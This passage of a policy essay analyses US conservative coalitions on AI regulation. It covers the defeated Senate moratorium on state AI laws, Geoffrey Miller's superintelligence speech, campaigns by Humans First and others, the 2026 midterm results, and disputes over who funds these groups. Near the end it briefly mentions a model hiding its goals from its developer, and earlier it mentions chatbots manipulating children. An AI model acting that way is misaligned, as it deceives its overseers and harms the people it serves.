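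Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected to the ban on behalf of children. It would have undone protections that the Texas legislature had just passed, and the legislature, which meets every two years, had already adjourned. She said she wanted Texas to keep its light touch, but she also thought it important that "we don't beta-test on our kids."

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, praised the rest of the bill and Trump's vision of American "AI dominance", but refused to accept a provision that took away their states' power to protect their citizens. Steve Bannon, who advised Trump in his first term and now hosts the podcast War Room, mostly attacked the companies, saying that "tech bros" could not go a decade without regulation.

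Religious conservatives tended to object to AI itself more than to the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that evangelicals believe God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works with Bannon, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind "among the most blasphemous endeavors". A group of ministers took a milder view, writing to the White House that May that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly" and did not want it to slow down.

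Republicans could pass the budget bill without Democrats, but only if nearly all their senators voted for it. Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin broke with their party over the ban. Ted Cruz of Texas, its main defender, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that cut it to five years and added a few exemptions. Bannon and others then angrily contacted Blackburn's office, and the deal collapsed. At about one in the morning, she and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed deleting the ban, and all but one senator voted with them.

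The margin overstates the opposition to the ban. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan group, said everyone had realised that "the votes weren't there", so supporters had no reason to keep voting for it. The rebels still did better than the House Republicans who had defended clean-energy credits in the same bill, but they had an easier job because deleting the ban cost the budget little.

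The populists blocked a law they considered bad and did not write a new one. But the vote also left states free to pass laws on severe risks, such as New York's RAISE Act, which makes the largest developers publish safety plans. Paxton and the governors were defending child protection, and the result also helped people worried about catastrophe.

In August 2025 technology investors tried again, launching Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants a single set of national rules to override state laws. *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the White House had tried at least twice to stop state bills on AI and child safety, in Utah and Florida.

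### Geoffrey Miller's speech

Two months after the vote, Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who calls himself a conservative, took the case against AI much further in a speech at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, including many administration staff, and JD Vance had built part of his reputation at earlier conferences. Miller later posted the text of the speech, "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything", on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025).

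Miller began with extinction, which he thinks superintelligence is more likely than not to cause. Many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" when he says this, so he spent most of the speech on what would happen if everyone survived. He predicted that AI tutors would teach children the values of the San Francisco Bay Area instead of their parents' values. Machines would learn any new job faster than people could retrain for it, so husbands would no longer be breadwinners and every family would live on welfare. Young people would prefer AI companions to spouses, and the companies' new "sand-god" (chips are made of silicon, which comes from sand) would compete with God. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate.

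Miller then asked for a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, enforced through strict rules and treaties, and for a campaign to shame anyone who tries to build it. This is nearly the opposite of AE Studio's pitch, which plays down the cost of safety. His audience already disliked technology companies, so a remedy that punishes those companies could make the danger easier to believe, whereas solution aversion might otherwise lead conservatives to doubt a danger that calls for such a drastic remedy. Miller reported good questions and plenty of interest from conservative media, but this is his own impression of his speech, and he didn't survey the audience.

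Miller also answered the objection that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. He said the two countries are racing off a cliff, and that once both see this, neither has any reason to cheat on a ban. This works if both governments think disaster is nearly certain, but Miller told the audience that most AI safety experts put the chance of doom at 20% or more. A government that believed the figure was 20%, and expected to dominate the world if disaster didn't happen, might well take the gamble, or fear that its rival would. Miller's reply is that the machine would end up in charge even if nobody died, but he would have to persuade Beijing of that as well.

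Some people who work on AI safety disliked the speech. Kaj Sotala, who has written about AI risk for many years, replied on LessWrong that he had expected to support an attempt to reach conservatives in their own language, but found the talk "demonizing anyone associated with building AI", including many safety researchers. Miller had listed "Rationalists", the community that LessWrong serves, among the people he said worship superintelligence as a god. Sotala expected listeners who agreed with Miller to dismiss the people who understand the technical problem best. Press coverage of the conference had already led to an argument on the forum between Miller and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong.

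Miller answered that regulation and treaties would not be enough without moral stigma, and that technical safety work is often "safety-washing" for companies that keep racing. He has a point, since a company that wanted to go faster could easily use AE Studio's negative alignment tax to justify doing so. But Sotala's objection matters more for anyone trying to get a policy written. A senator who agreed with Miller would need people who know how to test a model or verify a treaty, many of whom Miller says not to trust.

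### Three campaigns and a platform

In March 2026 several conservative groups formed the Alliance for a Better Future, which planned to spend at least $10 million that year, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. Its members include the Family Policy Alliance, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The launch announcement also listed the Heritage Foundation, but according to a correction in Mitchell's article, Heritage is not a member. Most of the campaign concerned children, and its launch video used the testimony of parents who had told Congress that chatbots harmed their children.

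The alliance calls itself "pro-innovation" as well as "pro-family", and it borrowed the national-strength argument too. "We cannot beat China by copying China's values," said its chairman, Tim Estes, in Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026). In the alliance's poll, likely voters preferred, by 77% to 13%, a candidate who wanted safeguards to one who said restrictions would let China get ahead. They rejected a version of the China argument, but the poll described the first candidate as supporting innovation and protecting minors, which few people would vote against. Like most advocates who run polls, the alliance didn't ask whether respondents would accept slower progress or a higher price.

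The next campaign went much further, asking the government to test the most powerful AI models and approve them before release. Humans First, a conservative group led by the activist Amy Kremer, organised a letter to Trump from Bannon, Steinhauser and dozens of his other supporters, which Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported on 18 May. Around three dozen of the signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* (2026). The signers wanted these checks because such models may help people to design biological weapons or break into critical infrastructure.

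The letter pointed out that the government already controls nuclear materials and certifies aircraft, and added that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, 2026). ClearPath had spent years telling Republicans that nuclear regulators were too slow, yet some of Trump's most loyal supporters were now citing nuclear controls as a model. This suggests that Republicans don't object to licensing in every field.

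They did not get it. The White House's prevailing view was that light regulation would win the AI race, and even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval. Trump's order in June set up voluntary evaluations for companies. The administration was already considering several options before the letter, so the letter's influence on even this milder policy is unclear.

Public First Action, which announced its $15 million Republican project in July, is a bipartisan nonprofit with one super PAC for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. It had raised $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The project opened with more than $7 million of advertising featuring Hawley, Senators Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ashley Moody of Florida, and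 Representative Byron Donalds of Florida, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

All four had already supported some kind of guardrail. Like ClearPath's super PAC, the project did more to reward existing allies than to win over opponents. In February, Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) described Public First's first Republican adverts, which had praised Blackburn for her work on child safety and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska for wanting to restrict chip exports. A Republican can take up either issue without saying anything about AI escaping human control.

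Then in October Humans First published a platform called "America First AI Policy", which combined stronger guardrails with export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Woolf notes that leading technology companies rely on visas for skilled foreign workers, so the visa restrictions could slow American AI as well as protect American jobs.

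AE Studio and the White House usually equate national strength with speed, so they see a rule that delays an American model as helping China. The Humans First platform suggests that a country can also be strong by keeping its best chips at home and refusing to release models that might help its enemies. If export controls keep China further behind, a three-month wait for testing is less risky for America. The America First Policy Institute, a separate organisation, makes a related argument in its *America First AI Agenda*, which calls acceleration without guardrails a failing approach because AI can't spread widely until the public trusts it.

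The combination has drawbacks for AI safety. Visa limits would also keep out foreign alignment researchers. Export controls may make China less willing to sign the kind of treaty Miller wants, though America could offer to lift them in negotiations. But the platform shows that a Republican can be hawkish about China and still want limits on American companies.

### What the November elections showed

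By July, Public First had backed candidates in 11 primary races and lost only one, according to a CNBC report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The candidate who lost was Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had co-written the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, roughly twice what its Republican super PAC spent on all its races.

The general election went worse for its Republicans. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, lists four who lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alexandra Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. Ricketts won. Gage concluded that the bet on Republicans who share the populists' worries about big technology companies "did not pay off this year."

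News reports mostly support this. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a Fortune tally in which most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) confirms the results for Marques and Ricketts. But Fortune counted only the closest races, and Gage's list of Republicans is incomplete. *Defending Our Values PAC* (Transformer, 2026), a page of spending records for Public First's Republican super PAC, shows that the super PAC also supported Celeste Maloy, Kevin Hern and John Cowan. If all three won, its record would be four wins and four losses. Measured by spending, it would still have done badly, because about $4.2 million of the $7 million it spent supporting candidates went toward the four known losers.

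Those losses are weak evidence about whether Republican voters like AI safeguards. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, by Gage's count, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that they won control of Congress. Leading the Future, which was on the other side of the AI argument, supported Republicans in three competitive general-election races, and all three lost. Because Republicans funded by both sides lost, their party explains the losses better than their backers' positions on AI do. A fair test would compare Public First's Republicans with others in equally competitive districts who got no AI money.

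Many voters also never heard the argument. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that most adverts from AI super PACs in Texas didn't mention AI, and NBC News found the same of Public First's adverts for Mealer and De La Cruz. ClearPath's super PAC did much the same in 2016. Such adverts may help win a seat and please the winner, but they don't make voters care about the subject.

Voters showed some hostility to the industry, rejecting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Gage sees this as the issue on which left-wing and right-wing populists agree. But people can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without having an opinion on whether the government should test the AI models it runs.

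The Alliance for a Better Future also backed Republican Senate candidates who lost, spending about $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa. Gage calls the alliance "pro-AI" and an ally of Leading the Future. That contradicts its launch announcement, and Mitchell named Leading the Future as an example of the groups the alliance hoped to counter. The confusion is understandable, though, because the alliance ran an advert in Kansas that, according to White, promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit".

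Michigan is the more serious case. The alliance was founded to demand strong guardrails on AI, yet it spent more than $1 million trying to defeat Rogers's opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, one of the few candidates who had called for a ban on superintelligence. It may have had other reasons to prefer Rogers, since its members care about much besides AI, but the spending suggests that some conservative allies will put their party ahead of AI guardrails when the two conflict.

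Republicans will still matter in the new Congress, because Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Public First will have to approach them after spending $600,000 to help defeat their colleague Gabe Evans of Colorado, who lost his seat to Manny Rutinel.

### Who pays for the conservative groups

Critics on the right say that Humans First only looks conservative. The group did change quickly. In March 2026 it was a nonpartisan movement, and both Joe Allen and Jeremy Ornstein, a former organiser for the left-wing climate group Sunrise, took part in a meeting it held in a New York church hall. The leader of its left-wing coalitions had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. A month later it relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" under Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White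 House on 6 January 2021.

The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traced the group to a project of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, whose early money came from Open Philanthropy. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls the group "astroturf", a fake grassroots movement, and argues that effective altruists needed a vehicle that conservatives wouldn't recognise as effective altruist. The Bull Moose Project, another group on the right, says the effective altruism movement hires enough Republicans to look bipartisan while Democrats run the operation. In July, Curtis (2026) repeated the charge in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*, written for Townhall, a conservative site.

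Kremer answered that the Center for AI Safety had received nothing from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, for several years, and that Humans First had separated from the center before she joined. She said of Moskovitz, "I don't know him." She said the break with the left was practical, because the two sides work and talk differently. She also said that stories about chatbots manipulating children had gotten her involved.

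The critics are right about the group's origins, but they probably draw the wrong conclusion from them. Paxton, Hawley and the governors fought the ban on state laws months before Humans First existed, so plenty of conservatives had reached these views without it. The October platform doesn't look like a disguise for effective altruism either, since some effective altruists favour open borders and would be unlikely to invent visa restrictions. Humans First would settle more by publishing its donors than Kremer can with denials.

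ClearPath could answer a similar charge more easily, because Faison was a Republican spending his own money. The conservative AI groups don't seem to have a donor like him.

The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism in September went beyond funding. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its head, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military. According to Forlini, the movement is a convenient enemy because about 70% of its members lean left, many work at AI companies, and attacking them can discredit worry about AI in general before Congress acts on it. So far the attacks don't seem to have eased public worry. In a recent Politico poll, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

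Public First has a different problem, which is its funding from Anthropic. Gage puts the company's gifts at $40 million by November. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, critics suspect Anthropic wants rules that would benefit itself. A company can sincerely want a rule that also hurts its competitors, so its motives are hard to judge from outside, but a Republican senator who accepts this help should expect criticism for it. The other side also has interested donors. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, backs a group called Innovation Council Action, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

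### Who joins, and what they want

This route attracts people who can put pressure on politicians. Kremer came from the Tea Party, Steinhauser from political campaigns, and Janet Kelly, who runs the Alliance for a Better Future, from the cabinet of a Republican governor of Virginia. Pastors, podcasters and bereaved parents have joined them. They can fill a hearing room, and Bannon's allies helped to defeat a Senate deal in one night. But few of them could design a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, or write a rule requiring that test. The foundation's fellowship, by contrast, has aides who can draft a bill but can't pressure politicians into voting for it.

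Some people have ties to both camps. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads Public First's Republican super PAC and also chaired the America First Policy Institute's AI team when it began, according to *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025). The team's policy director and researchers are more like the staff ClearPath trains. Hawley's office employs one of the foundation's fellows.

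Their aims only partly overlap with those of people worried about catastrophe. Miller wants to prevent extinction. The May letter asked for the rule that many safety advocates want, but mostly to stop people from misusing AI. The Alliance for a Better Future asks in its video whether "AI is going to control us", but the policies in its poll concern companies' liability for harm and chatbots that discuss suicide. Those laws could make companies more careful in general, but they would not reveal whether a model was hiding its goals from its developer.

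The differences would matter most in a bargain over a federal law. Suppose Congress offered mandatory tests for the most powerful models in return for cancelling state laws on AI. Someone who cares most about extinction might accept, but Paxton would probably refuse, because she would lose her protections for Texan children. If Congress instead offered strong national protections for children, many family groups might accept, even though New York's rules for the largest developers would disappear. Blackburn was ready to accept a five-year ban on state AI laws, with a few exemptions, until Bannon's side called her office.
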